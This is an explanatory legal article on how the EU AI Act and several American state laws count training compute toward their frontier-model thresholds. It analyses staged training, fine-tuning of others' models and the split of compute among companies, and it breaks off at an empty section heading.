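# Lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion when AI training is split under compute thresholds

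## What is a training-compute threshold, and what does it count?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by law. If computers perform more than that number while training an AI model, the law presumes the model to be risky or places duties on its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use 10^26, ten times as many. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, publish a safety plan, test the model for dangerous abilities and report accidents. Developers have far fewer duties for models below the threshold, and none under the American state laws.

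The rules for adding up training compute matter because so much depends on the total. Companies usually train a model in stages, sometimes in several data centres and sometimes starting from a model that another company built. They can also combine finished models into new ones. Someone has to decide which of these operations belong to the same model and to the same developer. The decision can save or cost a company close to the threshold money and time, so the company may plan its training accordingly. Tax lawyers are familiar with the question of how far such planning may go before it becomes a breach, but AI lawyers have hardly begun to answer it.

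### The basic terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in floating-point form, a computer's version of scientific notation. The number of FLOP measures the total amount of work, which is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise in FLOP per second. A fast chip that runs for an hour and a slow one that runs for a month can perform the same number of FLOP.

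The models these laws cover consist of numbers called parameters, or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's output. It begins with a pre-training run, a large run that gives the model its general abilities. During this run, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and the training algorithm corrects the weights after each batch.

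Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on less data and for a narrower aim, such as answering medical questions or following instructions politely. The mathematics is often the same as in pre-training, so the two differ more in scale and purpose than in technique. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage can use a small or large share of a model's training computation.

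Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation, so its abilities depend on more computation than its own training used. Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models, for example by averaging them, and the merging takes hardly any computation. Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which is text used to train another model or the next version of the same one.

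### How a developer estimates the total

Developers estimate training compute rather than counting each operation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer two estimation methods and let the provider choose. The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

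One method starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The Commission illustrates the formula with a language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the formula gives about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks, and 100,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time.

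The other method starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training process works backwards to find the correction. The Commission offers the formula for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. Other designs send each token through only part of the network, so using their full parameter count would overestimate the compute.

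The formula can also give too low a count because it ignores operations that grow with the length of the text a model reads at once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, treats this omission as harmless when the model's layers are wide relative to the text length. The Commission's footnote instead compares the text length with the total parameter count, and practically every language model has enough parameters to meet that condition. A provider that trains on very long texts would get a better estimate by calculating compute from hardware use.

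Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 4.0 trillion tokens uses 6 × (4×10^11) × (4.0×10^12) = 9.6×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. The model crosses the threshold at roughly 4.17 trillion tokens, and at 4.2 trillion the total is about 1.01×10^25. A developer that ends pre-training at 4.0 trillion tokens has 4×10^23 FLOP left, which is enough for about 167 billion tokens of fine-tuning if fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. If it does not count, the threshold places no limit on fine-tuning. The same model would need nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent in compute estimates, much more than the 5 per cent difference between 4.0 and 4.2 trillion tokens.

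### The thresholds now in force or enacted

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act sets the EU threshold, and recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes what counts toward the total. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces it in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a sweeping amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended text.

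Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, and a presidential decree sets its compute threshold.

| Law | Line | Counting words | Person bound | Main duties | Wording from |
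|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) and recital 111 | More than 10^25 FLOP | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training"; this takes in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" | Provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack | European Commission |
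| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | "integer or floating-point operations"; these include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" | Frontier developer: a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or "intends to use" that much computing power | All: transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers: published safety framework; regular summaries of risks from internal use | AGORA |
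| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California; "person" includes a group "acting in concert" | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | A person who "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model; "person" as in New York | Close to New York's; large developers must also file a disclosure statement from 2027, and publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
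| South Korea AI Basic Act, Article 32, and decree | 10^26 FLOP or more | Cumulative computation used for training (paraphrase) | AI business operators | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; monitor and respond to safety incidents | Paraphrase of the Act and decree |

The three American laws define a "large" developer as one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Compute determines whether a law applies at all, but only large developers carry its heaviest duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three statutes as a common template that has in effect become a national standard. South Korea's decree uses its compute figure together with criteria on technology and risk, so the figure alone may not determine whether the law applies there.

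Compute thresholds have a different legal effect under the EU AI Act than under the three state laws. The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore carries systemic risk. A provider may try to rebut the presumption but must produce the evidence. The European Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because the Act already requires those safeguards for models with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In the three states, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. A foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) trained with 9.9×10^25 operations falls outside these laws and one trained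 with 1.01×10^26 falls inside them, regardless of their capabilities.

All of these thresholds can change. The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and according to its FAQ on the guidelines, it must do so when technology requires. The threshold in the FAQ was still 10^25 in April 2026. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether the legislature should update the definition of a frontier model.

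### What goes into the count

Under Recital 111, computation counts toward the total if the developer uses it for activities meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission concludes from this that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, especially any compute that directly updates its parameters. The Commission gives no complete list in its guidelines because it considers the methods too varied and too quick to change.

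They let a provider exclude evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because testing does not improve the model. A provider may also exclude exploratory research that benefited the model only through what the engineers learned from it, the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning, and calculations repeated only to save memory. The total includes the compute used to train any weights merged into the model, but not the compute used to train a distillation teacher.

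The guidelines also give a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP. Training compute above it indicates that a model that generates language, or produces images or video from text, is a general-purpose AI model. For this test, the provider counts only the compute that directly updated the parameters. To determine whether the model has systemic risk, the provider counts the wider, cumulative amount. One model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines, and a developer that compares the narrower one with the 10^25 threshold is using the wrong measure.

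The state laws have no equivalent of the EU's purpose test. They require the total to include computation from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The word "include" leaves room for other computation, such as generating synthetic data, but the laws give courts little guidance on whether to count it. The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material modifications, so a developer might argue that a trivial adjustment does not count. That argument would make little practical difference, because a trivial adjustment uses few operations.

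A larger difference is that the EU recital refers to activities before deployment, while the American definitions have no such end point and cover "any subsequent" fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Commission narrows this gap by treating everything the same provider later does to a model as part of one lifecycle. In its view, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

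The definitions also differ in how they treat planned computing power. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power, so an internal budget for the run can be decisive evidence on the first day. Illinois's definition omits those words and covers a person who "initiates" training of a frontier model with computing power that meets the specification. A developer could contend that it did not meet the specification until the run had passed 10^26. The likelier reading is that starting a run of that size is enough, since the word "initiates" would otherwise add nothing. The EU rule has a similar effect, because a provider must notify the Commission when it becomes known that the model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends.

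The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations, which it defines as operations involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, the Act would count almost no operations in a training run done purely in integer arithmetic. The Commission's guidelines direct providers to count all operations equally, independently of floating-point precision. An operation on 8-bit floating-point numbers therefore clearly counts as much as one on longer floating-point numbers, but it is not clear that the guidelines cover integer operations. The gap matters little in practice while developers train mainly in floating-point formats. If that changed, a court would have to choose between the Act's wording and its evident aim, a choice that also arises when training runs are divided.

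### Where the American wording came from

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 such operations, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also covered large computing clusters, based on their speed in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

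California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, which used the same number and added a minimum training cost. In the version described by California Assembly analysts, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations produced another covered model. A new state body would have set the compute thresholds from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

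SB 53 succeeded SB 1047 the next year and dropped the dollar figure, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted at the time. In December 2025, New York's RAISE Act combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million and had a separate clause for models distilled from frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 amendment removed the cost test, as California had, along with the distillation clause. It also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

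Dropping the cost test made the laws simpler, because developers no longer have to price their computing time. It also means a company can't avoid the laws just by training cheaply, for instance on discounted or older machines.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but they cannot measure them before a model exists, and can do so only imperfectly afterwards. Developers can estimate compute earlier. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, they plan and allocate computing resources before training starts, so they can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission adds that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. It calls that figure an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one at present.

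California's case for a compute threshold had more to do with who would bear the burden. An analysis for the California Legislature of an earlier version of SB 53 records a supporter's argument that a threshold of 10^26 operations would confine the bill to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The findings in the enacted text also refer to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. When the Department of Technology reviews the definition, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but outside verification is harder because the developer holds the logs and chip counts.

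Supporters of thresholds also argue that a developer who trains with less compute to escape the law will, other things being equal, produce a less capable model. The law then covers one fewer model, but society also faces less risk, so this kind of avoidance partly serves the law's purpose. On this view, a compute threshold is harder to game than most legal thresholds.

Training compute is a better guide to capability over large differences than over small ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as a power of its training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer uses the compute efficiently. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on 4.2 trillion tokens instead of 4.0 trillion raises the compute from 9.6×10^24 to 1.01×10^25 FLOP and lowers the error by about a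 quarter of one per cent. Prediction error is not the same as capability, and particular skills can improve at a different pace. Still, while a model far below the threshold is weaker, a developer that trims a run by five per cent to stay just under it avoids the duties and gives up very little.

Progress in training methods further weakens the link between compute and capability. If a new method produced the same abilities with half the compute, a model that used to need 1.2×10^25 FLOP would need only 6×10^24 and would no longer fall under the EU presumption. Cheaper and faster chips don't reduce the number of operations a given model needs, but they let less wealthy companies afford 10^26 operations, so a threshold meant for the richest developers gradually covers others too. The AI Act lists improved algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for the Commission to adjust the Act's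 thresholds or add benchmarks.

The EU threshold can also become too broad over time. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models, so that standard rises as those models improve. A fixed threshold of 10^25 will eventually cover models that are far behind the most advanced ones. These totals also exclude the computation a model uses after release when it works longer on a problem before answering, which can improve its results too.

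These objections are reasons not to treat the threshold as a measure of danger. They are weaker against using it to decide which developers should come forward and be examined, provided that someone revises it and can also reach dangerous models below it. The EU can reach such models by designating them. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, but it left the problem to future legislation. A developer that stays below the threshold therefore has more to gain in California than in the EU.

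### What a developer near the line can do

A company whose planned run comes out slightly above a threshold can use less compute to stay below it. It trains the 400-billion-parameter model on only 4.0 trillion tokens and uses little compute afterwards, so it never performs the operations that would have triggered the duty. The company may have chosen 4.0 trillion only because of the law, but it has not hidden any of the compute it used. In the EU, the Commission may still designate the model.

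Instead of using less compute, a developer can arrange for some of it to fall outside the legal total. The model receives as much training, or nearly as much, but part of the work belongs to a different model, a different developer or an excluded activity. For example, a partner company might carry out the last 0.2 trillion tokens of training under its own name. Dividing or altering computing work to stay under a threshold is called compute structuring. It is also avoidance if the parties conceal nothing and state nothing false. Simply using less compute is avoidance too. Avoidance can fail, because a court may look past the form of the arrangement and count the partner's training toward the developer's total.

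A company can also hide its compute. If its total has crossed the threshold under the current rules, the duty applies, and a company that escapes it through concealment, a false figure or deliberate silence is committing evasion, even if it had a commercial reason for dividing the work.

The last two courses can look alike from outside, as with the partner's 0.2 trillion tokens, because the chips perform the same operations in both. If the law excludes those tokens from the developer's total, the developer has nothing to report. If the law includes them, the developer has a model at 1.01×10^25 FLOP and two weeks to notify the Commission, and it is evading the Act if it knows this and says nothing.

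## Does training in stages, or fine-tuning someone else's model, restart the count?

A developer that trains its own model in stages does not restart the count under the EU guidelines. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, which builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later does to the model counts as part of the same model, before or after release. The Commission took this broad view because developers keep compressing, merging and distilling their own models, which makes it hard to tell where one model stops and another starts.

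### One developer, several stages

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, sells access to it, and six months later trains the same weights for another 6×10^24. Neither stage reaches the 10^25 threshold alone, but the lifecycle rule adds them together, for a total of 1.4×10^25. The model crosses the threshold a third of the way through the second stage, but the notice is due earlier because the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training and then monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. The company has two weeks to give notice from when it can reasonably foresee the crossing, usually when it commits chips to the second stage.

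The company might reply that recital 111 counts work done "prior to deployment", and that it deployed the model after the first 8×10^24 floating-point operations. This argument is weak. Article 51(2) refers to the cumulative computation used for training and sets no cut-off date, and the recital's list of what the total includes is not exhaustive. The second stage also takes place before the company deploys the improved version. A court could still read the recital more strictly than the Commission does.

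California's wording leads to the same result at ten times the scale. A developer that uses 8×10^25 operations and later another 6×10^25 has a model at 1.4×10^26, because continued pre-training with three-quarters of the original compute is plainly a material modification. The six-month gap affects only when the duties begin. A developer that planned both stages at the outset was a frontier developer from the first day of training, while one that decided on the second stage later became a frontier developer when it made that decision.

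Under California law, it matters little whether a frontier developer's release is a new model or an update. The developer must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model and also for "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The counting rule is less settled for branches than for stages. A company might use one pre-training run of 8×10^24 FLOP as the base for two products and train each for a further 1.5×10^24. Each product's total is then 9.5×10^24, but a literal reading of the lifecycle rule treats the two products as one model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The Commission's general counting rule supports separate totals, because it counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the further training of one product added nothing to the other.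 Separate totals are the more sensible reading unless the company later merges the branches.

### What makes a run a new model

A developer does restart the count if it begins a new large pre-training run from random weights. The old model's compute doesn't count toward the new model, even if the developer's engineers learned a great deal from building the old one.

Changing the architecture does not by itself restart the count. The European Commission requires a provider that builds existing weights into a model, for example by using them as the starting values of a new run, to include the compute that trained those weights. A redesigned model therefore starts from zero only if its initial weights are random. Calling the later run a fresh "large pre-training run" would not help the provider, because the inherited compute would count even if the result were a new model. The Commission's guidelines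 do not explain how to apportion compute when a developer copies only some of the old layers. Read literally, they count all the compute that trained the old model.

The same rule covers a developer that enlarges an old model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) call this model expansion in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training, and the larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. They concluded that the AI Act would probably count both the original training and the training after expansion, and the Commission's later guidelines support this conclusion. A model trained with 7×10^24 FLOP, enlarged, and trained with 5×10^24 more has a total of 1.2×10^25. In California, enlarging a model and training it further would almost certainly be a material modification.

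Adding up the compute from every stage does not account for what a developer saves by expanding a smaller model instead of training the larger one from scratch. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, the savings ranged from 20 to 76 per cent. With a saving of half, the correct count for a model that would otherwise need 1.5×10^25 FLOP is only 7.5×10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed lower thresholds for enlarged models, at 5×10^24 FLOP in the EU or 2×10^24 on a cautious view. Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws make such an adjustment.

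### The 15 per cent proposal

American law was less clear about how to count training done in stages before California's statute. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the revoked Executive Order 14110 left open whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. A developer with a model below the threshold could therefore have continued training it on general data, called the work fine-tuning, and argued that the order did not apply. They found a similar gap in California's vetoed SB 1047, which counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold.

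Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to count fine-tuning only when it becomes a disguised second round of training, a point they defined as the smallest amount of compute that reliably makes a model better. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, and developers do it very often. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for regulators to follow.

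Their calculation uses data from the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how language models improve with compute. Prediction error in those data varied by about 1 per cent for reasons unrelated to compute, so they took a fall of 2 per cent as the smallest improvement that one could trust with 95 per cent confidence. With error falling as compute to the power of 0.15, the required increase is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

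A developer thus needs 14.4 per cent more compute, rounded up to 15. Fine-tuning would count towards the threshold only if it used more than 15 per cent of the original compute, whether in one instalment or several.

The figure depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues reported, the same 2 per cent improvement takes roughly 50 per cent more compute. The calculation also covers only more training of the same kind, whereas fine-tuning uses chosen data and can improve a model much more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on particular tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute.

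When a single developer does all the training, legislators and the Commission have since chosen a simpler rule that counts fine-tuning from the first operation. The EU still uses a relative cut-off to decide when someone who modifies another company's model takes on duties.

### When a second developer continues the work

Recital 97 of the AI Act recognises that developers may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one. The framework paper *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) concludes from this recital and the Act's definition of a provider that a company may become a provider by placing a modified model on the market. The Act does not specify how large the modification must be.

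The European Commission considers a downstream modifier, meaning a developer that changes someone else's model and does not act on the original developer's behalf, to be the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says modifiers must exceed a third to become providers, which is firmer than the Commission's wording.

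The Commission made the cut-off relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, and it did not want to discourage work on small models. It gives no calculation for choosing a third. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's formula, a third more compute lowers prediction error by about 4 per cent, twice the smallest improvement they count as detectable. With the exponent of 0.05, it lowers the error by only 1.4 per cent.

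A modifier whose compute exceeds the threshold takes on documentation, copyright and data-summary duties, but only for its own modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

Many modifiers do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of a legal threshold. That is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

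If the original model has no systemic risk, the one-third rule uses the narrower of the guidelines' two compute totals, which excludes, for example, compute used to generate synthetic data. A modifier may therefore have to compare the compute it used with a smaller number than the one the original provider checked against 10^25.

### A total above the threshold and nobody to report it

Suppose company A trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. Company B, which is independent of A, downloads them and trains the model with another 2.9×10^24 FLOP. The finished model has received 1.19×10^25 FLOP. A's model is below 10^25, so A has nothing to notify. A third of A's compute is 3.0×10^24, so B is just below the threshold for becoming a provider. If one company had done all this work, it would have had to notify the Commission.

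The guidelines contain no example of this kind. The conclusion that neither company has to notify is an inference from their wording, and the European Commission has not adopted it. The difficulty is that the model meets the test for systemic risk but has no provider to perform the duties. The AI Act applies the presumption of high-impact capabilities to a model, and the Commission's rule on inherited weights would put this model at 1.19×10^25. The duties, however, fall on a provider, and B is not one under the indicative criterion.

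The Commission could still bring B within the rules under the "significant change" standard. A change in systemic risk is one of the changes the Commission names, and B turned a model that the presumption didn't cover into one that it does. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could rely on that change even though B used less compute than that. B would answer that its extra training, at 32 per cent of the original, made the model only slightly better, and that crossing the fixed line for the presumption involves no jump in real danger.

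B has the stronger argument under the guidelines, because they use one third as an indication of when a change becomes significant. The argument is more even under the Act, because a court could hold that B developed a model above 10^25, placed it on the market under its own name, and is therefore its provider. Even then, the Commission would find it hard to justify fining a company that had followed its published criterion in good faith.

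Small changes in the facts also alter the result:

- If 1×10^24 of A's compute went into generating synthetic data, the narrower count leaves 8×10^24, and a third of that is about 2.7×10^24. B's 2.9×10^24 is now above the line. B becomes the provider of a model whose cumulative total is still 1.19×10^25, and it has to notify.
- If B cannot find out or estimate A's figure, the fallback for a model without systemic risk applies, and B has used almost 90 times the 3.3×10^22 it allows. B becomes a provider, though it may not know that the model's total is above 10^25.
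- If B's estimate of its own compute is 4 per cent too low, it has in fact used more than 3.0×10^24. The Commission tolerates errors of 30 per cent in estimates, so a margin this thin gives B little security.

The phrase "on behalf of" also matters. If A engages B to carry out the later training, B's 2.9×10^24 belongs to the lifecycle of A's model, and A has to notify. If B commissioned the original model from A and places the result on the market, B is the provider from the beginning and has to add both amounts. Between these cases, the Commission looks at the circumstances and treats control over the weights as important, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online interface. If A keeps the weights on its own servers and B only submits training data, there is a good argument that A is modifying its own model. The example of the unreported total is therefore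 strongest when the weights are open and B has its own reasons for the training. A contract that merely calls B independent may not be enough to keep the two amounts separate.

Further modifiers widen the gap. Company C might take B's model and add slightly less than a third of its total compute, and companies D and E might then do the same. After four such modifications, the original 9×10^24 has grown to about 2.8×10^25 without any company adding more than a third. If "the original model" always means A's model, each company can add only 3.0×10^24, and the total after four modifications is about 2.1×10^25. The guidelines do not make clear which model counts as the original. The chain ends when one company adds more than a third. If C adds 4.0×10^24 to B's 1.19×10^25, C becomes a provider on either measure, must count the earlier compute, and must notify its model at 1.59×10^25.

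A related question is whether to add up the compute when a modifier returns to the same model. If B adds 2.9×10^24 FLOP in spring and the same amount in autumn, it has used nearly two-thirds of A's compute. The Commission refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. Pistillo and Villalobos avoided the problem in their 15 per cent proposal by counting all fine-tuning together. The Commission's broad view of a model's life supports doing the same for the one-third threshold, since otherwise B could change its legal position by timing its releases.

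### Whether California charges B with A's compute

At ten times the scale, A trains with 9×10^25 operations and B adds 2.9×10^25, for a total of 1.19×10^26. California has no one-third rule, so whether the count restarts depends on two definitions in SB 53.

The definition of a frontier model probably includes A's compute. It counts compute from "the original training run" without specifying who must have carried it out, then adds compute from modifications "the developer applies" to an earlier model. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes the later modifications as those "applied to the model", without mentioning a particular developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise adds together compute from initial training and later modifications when applying the threshold. On this reading, B has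 produced a frontier model. B could object that "the developer" must be the same person throughout, which would exclude A's run, but the text does not require the earlier model to be the developer's own.

B is still not a frontier developer if the definition counts only B's own computing power. B has trained a frontier model, but the definition also requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. B has used 2.9×10^25 operations and A has used 9×10^25. On the natural reading, neither is a frontier developer, even though a frontier model exists.

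California's gap is therefore wider than the EU's. If A and B each used 9.9×10^25 operations, the finished model would have received almost 2×10^26, yet neither would be a frontier developer. Under a one-third rule, B would have become responsible long before that. New York uses the same definition but includes groups "acting in concert", so A and B could be counted together if they cooperated. Illinois omits the words about a person's intended use, so its regulators could more easily argue that anyone who trains a model past the threshold is covered, even if someone else supplied the starting weights.

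### The Thomson models

Thomson Reuters, the information and news company, provides a real case. In 2026 it built two models on open weights from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the company started from Qwen3.5-397B for its large model and Qwen3.6-35B for its small one, updated all the weights, and trained them for legal, tax and journalistic work. They estimated the compute with the Commission's hardware formula:

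| Stage | Thomson-1.0-Large (FLOP) | Thomson-1.0-Small (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 2.50×10^23 | 8.33×10^22 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.38×10^21 | 6.76×10^20 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 3.76×10^22 | 3.19×10^22 |
| Models scoring the answers, stage 1 | 5.80×10^21 | 1.06×10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 1.40×10^23 | 3.08×10^22 |
| Models scoring the answers, stage 2 | 2.00×10^22 | 5.59×10^21 |
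| Reported total | 4.60×10^23 | 1.63×10^23 |

Chen and colleagues compare these totals with 10^25 and conclude that neither model triggers the systemic-risk duties. Their comparison leaves out the compute used to train Qwen, which the Commission would include in the model's cumulative total. Whether Thomson Reuters became a provider by modifying the model depends on a different threshold, a third of Qwen's training compute.

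A rough estimate of Qwen's compute is possible. The large base model uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, according to Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. Its number of training tokens has to be assumed. Qwen trained its earlier Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion, as *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports, and the same amount here would give:

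6 × (1.7×10^10) × (3.6×10^13) ≈ 3.7×10^24 FLOP

Thomson-1.0-Large used 4.6×10^23, or roughly 12.5 per cent of the base. That is below both the Commission's one-third line, which here is about 1.2×10^24, and Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 per cent. The combined total is about 4.1×10^24, below 10^25, so Chen and colleagues were probably right about systemic risk. Both results would hold even if the assumed token count were far off. Thomson Reuters would cross the one-third line only if Qwen had used fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens, and the combined total would pass 10^25 only if Qwen had used more than roughly 93 trillion.

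It is harder to tell whether the small model's 1.63×10^23 FLOP is more than a third of the compute used to train its base. It is if the base took less than 4.9×10^23 FLOP. A base that used 2.3 billion parameters per token and trained on 36 trillion tokens would have taken about that much.

It is unclear whether a modifier can base its estimate on an earlier model's training data. If it cannot, and the Qwen base has no systemic risk, the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^22 applies, and both Thomson models are well above it. Thomson Reuters would then be a provider with the ordinary duties, but not the additional ones for systemic risk.

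The company's own claims also weaken its position under the "significant change" standard. Chen and colleagues present Thomson as a "new general-purpose frontier model" and compare its improvement to the gains of several model generations. On their benchmarks, the large model's overall average rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent. A regulator could cite this as evidence of a significant change in capabilities, despite the small share of compute. However, the improvement was uneven, with the average for general tasks rising from 73.5 to 76.7 and coding falling from 43.9 to 39.9. The company also chose and ran the tests itself.

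An intermediate model shows even more clearly that compute can be a poor measure of a change in risk. Before the main training, the developers adjusted the values of the large Qwen model to produce Snowdon-1.0-Large, using 5.11×10^20 FLOP, or about 0.014 per cent of the base model's estimated compute. Its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3 per cent, but its score under adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, fell from 95.9 to 78.8 per cent. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications partly by kind. They treat reinforcement learning from feedback and the removal of safeguards as substantial, and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Their approach could capture a modification that changes a model's safety with very little compute, but companies would find it harder to apply than a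 threshold set as a fraction of compute.

Thomson Reuters may soon face the question of repeated modification. Chen and colleagues expect later generations to start from the company's own checkpoints, and suggest that the original open model will matter less with each one. But the compute count would grow, because each generation adds its training to the total for the weights it inherits. Three generations of the large model at the present scale would add about 1.4×10^24 FLOP, more than a third of the estimated Qwen base. If the Commission counts a modifier's work in the aggregate, Thomson Reuters would become a provider during the third generation.

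## Does spreading a run over several sites or companies change the count?

Splitting a training run across data centres does not lower the total counted toward the EU threshold or those of the three American states, because these laws count the operations that went into a model, wherever they were performed. Splitting a run among companies can matter more. The laws place their duties on particular persons, so someone has to decide which operations are attributed to each.

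### Counting the model or counting the building

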